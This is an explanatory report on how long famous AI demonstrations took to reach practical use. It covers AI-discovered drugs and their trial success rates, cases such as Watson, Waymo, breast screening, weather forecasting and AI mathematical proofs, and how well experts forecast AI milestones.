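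### Zasocitinib and the dispute over the label

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes red, scaly patches on the skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that contributes to the inflammation. The US company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it for at least $4 billion.

Takeda tested it in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 participants, comparing it with both a placebo and apremilast, an older pill. Takeda (2026) reports these results after 16 weeks:

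| Result | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin, first trial | 71.4% | 32.1% | 10.7% |
| Clear or almost clear skin, second trial | 69.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Serious adverse events | 3.0% | 1.5% | Under 1% |

Unlike the rentosertib result, this effect is too large, in groups this size, to plausibly be luck. In June 2026, zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug that blocks the same enzyme, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA is now reviewing Takeda's application and is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

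Approval of Nimbus's compound would not settle when AI first discovered a drug. Nimbus used machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a target that was already well known, and identified this one in 2020. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus's head of research and development, Peter Tummino, would not call it the "first AI-approved drug". Companies usually have reason to exaggerate how much AI they use, so his refusal deserves some weight.

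People disagree about which drugs count as AI-designed because AI can find the target, design the molecule, or predict how a molecule will behave, and there is no agreement on how many of these it must do. Insilico called its September trial the first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. But Generate Biomedicines had reportedly started giving patients GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, in phase 3 trials that January. Generate describes the antibody as "optimized using AI", so Insilico's claim depends on whether a drug optimised with AI counts as driven by generative AI.

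By a very loose standard, the first AI-discovered drug could date to early 2022, when AbCellera and Eli Lilly got emergency authorisation for a COVID-19 antibody. Rogelberg (2025), in *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, cites it as an example of AI helping to discover a drug. If the standard is full approval and zasocitinib counts, the date may be 2027. If AI must have found both the target and the molecule, the date would be 2030 at the earliest, assuming rentosertib comes first. A forecast about "the first AI-discovered drug" can therefore be right or wrong by eight years depending on the definition, so forecasters should state theirs in advance.

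### Drugs that failed

Developers have dropped several drugs that once looked like early evidence for AI. DSP-1181 was one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter trials. Its developers abandoned it after phase 1 even though it appeared safe, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Recursion's REC-994, for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working. BenevolentAI cut its workforce by 30% after disappointing results for its lead drug and later left the stock exchange.

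Exscientia stopped a cancer programme because a competitor's data suggested that drugs of the same type would not work well enough. Verge Genomics used AI to find VRG50635, a potential treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the drug got no further than an early-stage trial.

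Companies often give vague reasons for dropping a drug, and some of these decisions were partly commercial. Still, lack of benefit comes up more often in these cases than poor chemistry. A better prediction of how REC-994 fits a protein would probably not have helped if acting on that protein does little for the disease. These cases cannot show how often AI-discovered drugs fail, because there are few of them and people only write about the failures of well-known drugs.

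### Success rates so far

In the best-known count, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises their results as 21 successes out of 24 in phase 1 (87.5%) and four out of ten in phase 2 (40%).

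The phase 1 result is much better than the FDA's 70%, and the phase 2 result is about normal. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, offers a possible explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target treats the disease. AI may have made companies better at designing safe, predictable molecules but not at choosing targets.

Andreas Bender and colleagues have a less flattering explanation, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Most AI companies worked on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with an ordinary drug aimed at an equally familiar target, but Jayatunga's figures are not matched this way. The 75 also include old drugs that AI paired with new diseases. Those should pass phase 1 more easily because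 people have taken them before.

The samples are also small. With 21 successes in 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true phase 1 success rate is about 68% to 97%, which just includes the usual 70%. With four successes in ten, the interval for phase 2 is 12% to 74%, so the true rate for AI drugs could be much lower than usual or more than twice as high.

Newer reviews have not resolved this. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, published in 2026, relies on the same 75 drugs, 67 of which were still in trials in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI-discovered compounds move through trials at about the same rate as others.

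### How much the chance of approval changes

A drug must pass every phase, so its chance of getting through all three is the product of the separate rates:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

The table starts with the FDA's rates, using 27.5% for phase 3 (the middle of the FDA's range), then substitutes the rates for AI-discovered drugs. The assumptions are that the phase 3 rate stays the same and that regulators approve every drug that passes phase 3.

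| Assumption | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Chance of passing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rates | 70% | 33% | 27.5% | 6.4% |
| AI rate in phase 1 only | 87.5% | 33% | 27.5% | 7.9% |
| AI rates in phases 1 and 2 | 87.5% | 40% | 27.5% | 9.6% |
| The same, with phase 2 at the bottom of its interval | 87.5% | 12% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| The same, with phase 2 at the top of its interval | 87.5% | 74% | 27.5% | 17.8% |

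Taken at face value, the AI rates raise the chance of success by about half. A company would need roughly ten drugs entering trials for each approval, compared with 16 at the usual rates. That would be worth a lot of money, but nine in ten drugs would still fail. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* reports that sceptics also think the failure rate could stay around 90%.

Even if every AI-discovered drug passed phase 1, the chance of passing all three phases would be only 9.1% if nothing else changed. Doubling the phase 2 pass rate would double the overall chance. Evidence from phase 2 is therefore far more important to a forecaster, but there is less of it.

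The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives historical phase 1 success rates of 40–65%, not 70%. The AI phase 1 rate is more than double 40% but only a quarter higher than 70%. Some of the more enthusiastic claims about AI drugs may therefore depend as much on the baseline chosen as on how well the drugs performed.

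The assumption about phase 3 could also be wrong in either direction. Better-chosen targets would help in phase 3 as well as phase 2. But if companies are too easily satisfied by small phase 2 trials, they will send weaker drugs into phase 3, and more will fail there.

### How much time faster discovery saves

Rentosertib is a good example of how long drug development takes, because Insilico has published dates for nearly every step. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company identified TNIK at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030. The dates after September 2026 are plans.

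| Step | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| From target to preclinical candidate | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 1.5 |
| From candidate to first phase 3 patient | Mid-2021 to September 2026 | 5.25 |
| Recruiting patients for phase 3 | September 2026 to November 2028 | 2.2 |
| Treating the last patients and analysing results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 1.1 |
| Application and review | December 2029 to September 2030 | 0.75 |
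| Total | | About 10.75 |

If discovery normally takes D years, AI makes it s times faster, and everything else takes R years, the total is

T = D/s + R

*TechBio 3.0* gives three to five years as the industry norm for getting from target to candidate, so discovery normally takes about four years. Everything after the candidate takes 9.25 years in Insilico's timetable, so the total without AI would have been about 13.25 years. Insilico cut discovery by 63%, to 1.5 years, which shortens the whole process by 19%, to 10.75 years.

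Even if discovery were instant, developing a drug would still take 9.25 years, a saving of 30%. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, made the same point at a press briefing, saying that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

Claims about faster discovery also need care. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the famous timeline for an earlier AI-designed molecule, which blocks an enzyme called DDR1, left out the time spent developing the model. The design work also relied heavily on what chemists already knew about that enzyme. Leaving out development time is reasonable for a company that will use the same model on many drugs, but it misleads someone trying to predict when a new technology will produce its first drug.

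Faster, cheaper discovery also lets a company test more candidates, a benefit this calculation leaves out. The investment bank TD Cowen surveyed 80 people in the drug industry and found that AI was cutting the time and cost of preclinical work by as much as 70%. Axios quotes one of the bank's analysts calling the aim "more shots on goal". At the usual 6.4% approval rate, doubling the number of candidates would eventually double the number of approved drugs, but only if companies could pay for twice as many trials and find enough patients.

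### Slow trials and weak predictions

Some people think no AI-discovered drug has been approved because trials take a long time, even for good drugs, while others think it is because AI still cannot predict the things that matter most. Both of these common explanations are partly right, and they explain different parts of the delay.

Clinical trials would be slow even if every prediction were perfect. Insilico expects to spend more than two years recruiting 320 people with a rare disease and another year treating the last of them. A better model of TNIK's shape would not shorten either step. David Siderovski, a pharmacologist whom Rogelberg interviewed, said that regulators deliberately make the process slow enough to check that drugs are safe and effective, and that AI companies usually speed up only one small part of it. Funding has also been a problem. Investors made more than 40 deals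 with AI drug companies in 2021 but fewer than 20 in roughly the first eight months of 2025, as interest rates stayed high.

So many trials fail because companies are poor at predicting which drugs will work. Companies test drugs they expect to help patients, so each trial that fails for lack of benefit reflects a wrong prediction. The analyst Scott Schoenhaus told Rogelberg that "human biology is still a mystery" however much data a company has. Murdoch hopes that Isomorphic's researchers will one day be completely confident that a drug will work before they test it. That would prevent most failed trials, though regulators would presumably still require a successful trial.

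The lack of an approval by December 2026 barely helps to decide between the two explanations. At the usual success rate, about five of Jayatunga's 75 drugs should eventually reach the market. But most of the drugs still in trials in 2023 were in phase 1 or 2, years from approval. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, there might easily have been no approvals yet. Phase 2 and 3 results are more informative because weak predictions show up there first. The phase 3 trials of GB-0895 should produce results in late 2028 or early 2029, and the rentosertib trial in late 2029.

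### The missing link to AlphaGo

The two most advanced drugs would probably exist even if AlphaGo had lost to Lee Sedol. Insilico identified TNIK as a target about a year before AlphaFold 2's success, and its chemists used a laboratory-measured structure of the enzyme. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020 by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, a method much older than AlphaGo. Both companies may have benefited from the excitement about AI after 2016, but that is a much weaker connection than a shared method or team.

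Zasocitinib did not come from AlphaGo, so if the FDA approves the drug in March 2027, the 11 years between the two successes would not measure how long AlphaGo's success took to spread to medicine. A rejection would not count against AlphaGo either.

Isomorphic Labs does provide that connection, through Hassabis, DeepMind and AlphaFold. If it chose its first successful candidate in 2026 and then moved at the pace Insilico plans for rentosertib, approval would come in about 2035, 19 years after AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Approval would come later if the drug were for cancer and its trials took the average 10.8 years, or if the first candidate failed, as most do.

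## How long other AI demonstrations took to reach use

The decade or more between the Go match and a medicine may be unusually long or ordinary. Other famous AI demonstrations can help settle this, but only if the list includes those that never reached use. The table below therefore covers demonstrations that were famous at the time, whatever came of them. Routine use means that an organisation keeps relying on a system in its ordinary work, outside a trial.

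| Demonstration | Use that people predicted | First routine use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, May 1997 | Drug research, weather forecasting, financial risk, data mining | None that can be traced to the chess system | Unknown |
| Five vehicles finish the DARPA desert race, October 2005 | Unmanned military vehicles, later self-driving cars | Driverless taxis open to the public in Phoenix, October 2020 | 15 years |
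| Six vehicles finish the DARPA Urban Challenge, November 2007 | The same | The same | Almost 13 years |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, February 2011 | Diagnosis and treatment advice | None that lasted | Almost 16 years without lasting use |
| A deep network wins the ImageNet contest, autumn 2012 | Photo search, later reading medical scans | Photo search, May 2013; breast screening, November 2021 | Under 8 months; 9 years |
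| Programs beat professionals at poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2, 2017 to 2019 | Negotiation, cybersecurity, military planning | None publicly documented | 7 to almost 10 years so far |
| AI weather models match the best conventional forecasts, 2022 to 2023 | Faster and cheaper forecasts | European forecasting centre, February 2025 | Over 2 years |
| AI earns a silver-medal score at the mathematical olympiad, July 2024 | Help with research mathematics | Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 (a research result) | Just over 2 years |

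ImageNet fits the selection rule least well, because in 2012 it was famous mainly among researchers. It also has two very different lags between demonstration and use.

### Deep Blue and the game-playing programs

Soon after Deep Blue's win, IndustryWeek's *Thomas J. Watson Research Center* suggested that the same computing speed would help with data mining, weather forecasting, financial risk and the molecular simulations used in drug research. IBM retired the machine to the Smithsonian and in 1999 opened a Deep Computing Institute to work on business and technical problems. IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, credits the machine with helping drug companies develop new medicines but doesn't name any, so readers can't check or date the claim.

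Deep Blue ran on a type of supercomputer that IBM was already selling before the match against Kasparov. Customers would presumably have used those machines for finance and chemistry even if he had won. The clearest benefit of Deep Blue that IBM describes is better training tools for chess players.

In January 2017 Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands. Its makers suggested uses in negotiation, cybersecurity, military strategy and medical treatment planning. DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five later beat professionals at video games. None of these systems has a publicly documented routine use outside games. But a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, who led the poker project, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 million, and the military might not disclose the results.

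### Watson in cancer care

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. On 17 February, the day after the last episode aired, IBM (2011) announced a plan to use the system in diagnosing and treating patients. It expected the first commercial products in 18 to 24 months.

IBM met that deadline in February 2013, when it announced its first commercial Watson products for health care, including one for cancer that it was developing with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital. A forecast that IBM would launch a product would have been correct, but the products did not turn out to be useful.

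In 2015, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* described Watson as struggling to find answers in health care. Two years later, Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that Watson for Oncology based its treatment advice on information people gave it about how to treat patients with particular characteristics, rather than on its own insights from medical data. IBM's executives conceded that the product was still at an early stage after nearly six years of development, but said it was improving rapidly and saving doctors time.

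The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had by then dropped its own Watson project after spending $62 million, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*. The trade magazine MM+M reports that by 2018 more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects. Quartz's *Where did IBM go wrong with Watson Health* reports that IBM discontinued Watson for Oncology and, after more than a decade, sold the health business in parts to a private equity firm.

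Each *Jeopardy!* clue has one accepted answer, so IBM could test Watson on thousands of old clues whenever its engineers changed something. Cancer care has no comparable set of accepted answers. Good doctors disagree about treatment, the outcome may take years to appear, and no one can observe how the same patient would have done on a different drug. The records were also a problem. According to Telehealth and Telecare Aware, researchers at the University of North Carolina found early on that their genetic data was messy and full of gaps. Regulation does not explain the failure, because IBM could sell Watson for Oncology without FDA approval.

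### From the desert race to driverless taxis

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its first race for driverless vehicles in March 2004. The best entry covered about 7 of the 142 miles. Nineteen months later, on 8 October 2005, four vehicles finished a 132-mile course in the Nevada desert, and a fifth finished the next day. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours 53 minutes.

DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) shows how the organisers made the task manageable. They set a speed for each stretch of the course, gave teams the exact route two hours before the start, and had a staffed vehicle follow every entrant with a remote emergency stop. The agency considered the result conclusive proof that vehicles could drive themselves over rough ground at useful speeds, but warned that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge", especially in cities.

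Congress had set a goal of making one-third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. A year before that deadline, DARPA (2014) credited the races with sparking major advances, but the military projects it listed were still efforts to improve and deploy the technology. Civilian use came first, although the military had paid for the races.

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and hired several people from the DARPA teams, including Stanley's leader, Sebastian Thrun. In September 2012, co-founder Sergey Brin made a forecast that reporters interpreted differently. *Google's self-guided car isn't just about automobiles* (Naughton, 2012) reported that Google would bring autonomous vehicles to market in five years. TechSpot's *Google driverless cars coming within next five years* reported that everyone would have access to them by then. The first version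 came true about three years late, in one city, and the second had still not come true in December 2026.

Each step towards that service removed a restriction. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a prototype with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. The project, by then a company called Waymo, began carrying selected passengers around Phoenix in 2017. New Atlas notes that every car still had a safety driver when Waymo launched its taxi app in late 2018. Waymo (2020) announced driverless rides for the general public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020, fifteen years to the day after the desert race.

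Even then the service covered only part of one metropolitan area. By November 2026 Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas and had added freeways in five. It suspended the freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began restoring them in late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). On 5 November three of its cars entered another construction zone. The next day, one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

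California's vehicle regulator banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five markets, and that nobody had been hurt in the construction-zone incidents. City rides continued. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt in a year.

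The cars' average record is still good. Fortune reported in November 2026 on Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A good average is compatible with the freeway failures. KataGo, too, beat almost everyone but kept losing in one unusual kind of position. A regulator can decide whether to let a driverless service run at all based on how its cars handle unusual situations.

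### Image recognition and breast screening

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for a yearly contest. In 2012 programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. A deep network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto got 15.3% wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Google bought the group's company, and in May 2013 launched a photo search that used the same kind of network to let people find their pictures of sunsets, for example, without having labelled them.

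Medical scans looked like an obvious next use. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Mammography, the X-ray screening of healthy women for breast cancer, is a good test of that forecast because hospitals have large archives of old scans and know which women turned out to have cancer.

Denmark's Capital Region began using AI in its ordinary screening programme in November 2021, five years after Hinton's remark. Lauritzen and colleagues reported in 2024 that the region found more cancers with AI and that radiologists had about a third less reading to do. Radiologists still read the scans, but the software sorted them by risk so that one radiologist rather than two could read those least likely to show cancer.

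Comparing one year with the next cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the programme. A Swedish trial addressed this by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

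The most informative measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. A fall in interval cancers suggests that screening is catching dangerous cancers earlier, whereas finding more cancers at screening does not necessarily help, because some would never have caused harm. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The researchers had to wait about two years after screening to count them, and faster software could not have shortened that wait.

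This evidence came over 13 years after ImageNet and four years after routine use began in Denmark. Drugs follow the opposite order, since regulators want large trials before doctors can prescribe them. Early use is not always a sign of value. American hospitals widely adopted an older generation of software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, but Lehman and colleagues found in 2015 that it had not made radiologists more accurate.

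### Weather forecasts

In November 2022, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu-Weather, a network that had learned to predict the weather from about four decades of past data. DeepMind released GraphCast the next month. Supercomputers produce conventional forecasts by solving the equations of physics for the whole atmosphere. The new models were at least as accurate on many measures and could produce a ten-day forecast in about a minute or less.

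The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the best conventional models, began issuing forecasts from its own AI model in February 2025. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, according to AFP. Meteorologist Michael Lowry wrote in September 2026 that DeepMind's latest hurricane model had predicted storms' paths better than the Hurricane Center's official forecasts so far that season, by up to 30% five days ahead.

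Weather offices were unusually ready to adopt AI models. They already issued forecasts every day and checked them against the actual weather, so they could run an AI model beside the old one for months and compare their accuracy, without a bad AI forecast doing any harm. The task in the demonstration was also the job forecasters wanted done, which was never true of chess or poker. The new models did not have to replace the whole forecasting system, because they learned from records that physics-based models had helped to produce.

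### From an olympiad medal to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics advanced fastest among the fields with difficult goals. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system earned a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

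Over the next 16 months, the gap between olympiad problems and open research problems turned out to be smaller than it looked. Olympiad problems are hard, but the people who set them already know the answers, and a talented teenager can solve one in an afternoon. Open research problems may need ideas that nobody has had.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up" by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

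The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours exclude some of the human thinking behind the proof. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force.

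Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. Bernhard Riemann had proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Alpöge guided the approach, and Anthropic's model Claude did more and more of the work as the proof neared completion. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

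Other major results came between these two. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and solved half of the prize problem on quantum Yang–Mills theory. A few prize problems were still open in early December, including P versus NP, perhaps the best known.

The Navier–Stokes result came just over two years after the silver medal, and the Riemann result almost two years and four months after it. Both are research results rather than practical uses, so they are comparable to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2020, not to an approved drug. Engineers do not need the Navier–Stokes proof to calculate the flow of air over a wing. Many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption, but most software that depends on prime numbers will run as before.

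The silver medal in 2024 was a good sign of what was coming in mathematics, but only partly a cause of it. AlphaProof was a narrow system, whereas the gold medals and the later proofs came from general-purpose models that companies were improving at enormous expense for many other reasons.

### What separates short lags from long ones

Three explanations for these differences come up repeatedly: whether a computer can score attempts automatically, as it can in Go; whether the work needs physical experiments, which take time; and whether a regulator has to give permission. The next table applies these explanations to the predicted use, not the original demonstration. It leaves out Deep Blue because nobody can date its effects.

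| Use | Automatic scoring | Physical experiments | Regulator's permission | Lag under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo search | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weather forecasts | Yes, within days | No | No | Yes |
| Mathematical proofs | Yes | No | No | Yes, to a research result |
| Breast screening | Partly, on old scans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driverless taxis | Partly, in simulation | Yes | Yes | No |
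| Cancer treatment advice | No | Yes | No | No |
| Negotiation and military planning | No | No | No | No |

If "partly" counts as no, the three uses with automatic scoring are exactly the three with short lags. There are 35 ways to choose three uses out of seven, so if the short lags were distributed at random, this match would occur about 3% of the time. All three would fall among the four uses without physical experiments 11% of the time, and among the five that need no permission 29% of the time.

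Those figures make the scoring explanation look stronger than it is. If "partly" counts as yes, its figure also becomes 29%, and anyone filling in the table today already knows how each case turned out. The three conditions also tend to occur together, so seven cases are too few to separate their effects properly.

Automatic scoring, regulation and the need for physical experiments don't fully explain how long AI systems took to reach use. Breast screening software took nine years, although developers could score it automatically on archived scans at any time. Watson for Oncology needed no regulator's permission and still failed. Regulation can explain only part of Waymo's 15 years, because the company chose to start in Arizona, which had some of the country's lightest rules for driverless cars. AlphaFold 2 depended on physical experiments but came into use almost immediately, because laboratories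 had already done them.

The harm a mistake can do may explain as much as any of the three. A photo search that returns the wrong photo is a nuisance, a forecaster can overrule an odd forecast, and Lean rejects a faulty proof before anyone relies on it, but a car that misreads a construction site can kill someone. This would also explain why regulators appear mainly in the rows with long lags, since governments tend to regulate things that can hurt people.

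Of these explanations, only scoring helps explain why poker and video game programs were slow to reach practical use. The most likely reason is that the games differ so much from practical tasks. A business negotiation, for example, has no fixed list of legal moves and no agreed way to score the result, so somebody would have to turn it into a game before a poker program could play it.

### Lags in medicine without AI

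Medical research had long lags well before AI. In the best-known measurement, from 2008, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues took treatments claimed to be effective in at least one study with 1,000 or more citations, and traced each back to the first publication or patent describing it. They found a median lag of 24 years, with the middle half of cases between 14 and 44 years, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*.

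That figure measures the time to a famous study, not to routine use, and some of those studies turned out to be wrong. Treatments whose benefits later research contradicted or reduced had a median lag of 44 years, compared with about 17 for the rest, partly because the first group included old substances such as vitamin E that researchers had returned to decades later. Working backwards from famous treatments also leaves out everything that failed. An earlier study, which Science-Based Medicine also quotes, followed 101 very promising laboratory findings published between 1979 and 1983. By 2003 only five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was in wide use.

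*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on how long research takes to reach patients, which people often say is 17 years. It found that three separate estimates of 17 years covered different parts of the process, and that one of them added together lags from unrelated studies. Their agreement is therefore mostly a coincidence. Lags for AI are also easy to compare wrongly, because one may end at a prototype and another at a product on sale.

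The most useful recent comparison, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), has a clearer start and finish. It followed 367 treatments for 54 diseases from the first published animal study. Among treatments that reached each stage, the median time was 5 years to a first study in people, 7 to a randomised trial and 10 to approval. Only 14 treatments were approved, so the ten-year figure is very uncertain. Of the treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, half had been tested in people and 5% had been approved.

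Later stages take time too. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* traced 22 new cancer treatments and found that they took about nine years on average to go from the first human trial to a recommendation in German guidelines.

The timelines for medical AI look ordinary by these standards. AI breast screening reached routine use nine years after ImageNet. Insilico plans for rentosertib to be approved a little over nine years after it chose the molecule, close to the ten-year median from animal study to approval.

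These medical studies also measure time from work on a particular treatment, whereas AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 were methods that someone still had to find a use for. If a chemist had used AlphaFold 2 to design a drug as soon as DeepMind released the code in July 2021, and had tested it in animals in 2022, the median time would put approval in about 2032. This assumes the drug was among the one in twenty that are approved.

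## How well experts forecast milestones and what followed

Past lags can help a forecaster estimate how long practical use will take once a method exists. Predicting when a milestone will arrive is a separate problem. People often cite AlphaGo as a case where experts got this badly wrong, and Hassabis said it came a decade early.

### Whether AlphaGo came ten years early

The ten-year figure came partly from Rémi Coulom, who designed the Go program Crazy Stone and told Wired that computers would need about another decade to win at Go. Coulom was a leading expert, but Brundage could find no careful survey showing that experts in general agreed with him, and other people had been more optimistic.

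About a year before the match, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take AI to reach superhuman level at Go. Bowling said five years at most. AlphaGo won well within that limit, but a win as late as about 2020 would also have fit his forecast.

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita made a more precise forecast by extending the trend in the strength of Go programs. He predicted that they would surpass the best human players in four years, which was one year off. His accuracy was partly luck, because progress then slowed, and Brundage thought that anyone redoing the calculation in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. DeepMind made up for the slowdown by using far more staff and hardware than earlier teams had.

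Coulom's estimate may have been reasonable for the small teams then working on Go. Brundage reports that game AI experts at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress. To predict the date, forecasters therefore had to predict who would fund such an effort, which they could not infer from trends in playing strength.

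### The 2016 survey

A few months after the Seoul match, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked leading AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones, and 352 replied. The questions covered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

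Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts six and a half years later. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then, and judged that ten had happened.

He also calculated a Brier score, which measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability of an event, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

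For example, the median researcher gave the Python milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten. Levermore looked at the forecasts for 5.5 years ahead and rounded down to the nearest stated probability, so this one counts as 10%. AI systems had learned to write such code by 2021, so the forecast scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. If they had not, it would have scored 0.01.

Across all 32 milestones the average was 0.21. Levermore compared this with what the researchers would have scored if their forecasts had been different.

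| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every milestone 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every milestone 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

The researchers were evidently about right on the overall pace but much worse at telling which milestones would come first. Nine out of 32 is 28%, and giving every milestone that same chance would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' own score. The shuffled score also makes the researchers look better than they were, because it comes from a single random draw. The average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27.

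Half of the eight milestones that the researchers had given at least a 50% chance had happened, compared with a quarter of the other 24. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. They had given AI an even chance of reaching the Angry Birds milestone within four years, but it had not done so after six. AI had recently won at Go when they made their forecasts, which may have made other games look easier than they were.

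### How wording moved the answers

Forecasts of general capability were much less stable. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes two ways Grace asked about human-level AI. The median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When she asked first about particular jobs, and then about machines being able to do all jobs better and more cheaply, the median was 2138. Grace regarded these as the same question, but the answers were 77 years apart.

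Question wording also affected forecasts of narrow milestones within Grace's survey. When asked how long it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, researchers said ten years. When Grace asked for the chance that it would happen within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. If no such song appeared in that time, the first answer would get a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.08.

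Alexander suspects that many of the researchers had never thought about these questions and made up an answer on the spot. A repeat of the survey in 2022 supports this. Nine of the milestones came earlier than the new respondents expected, and none came later. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. A program beat professional poker players in 2019, but the median forecast in 2022 for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

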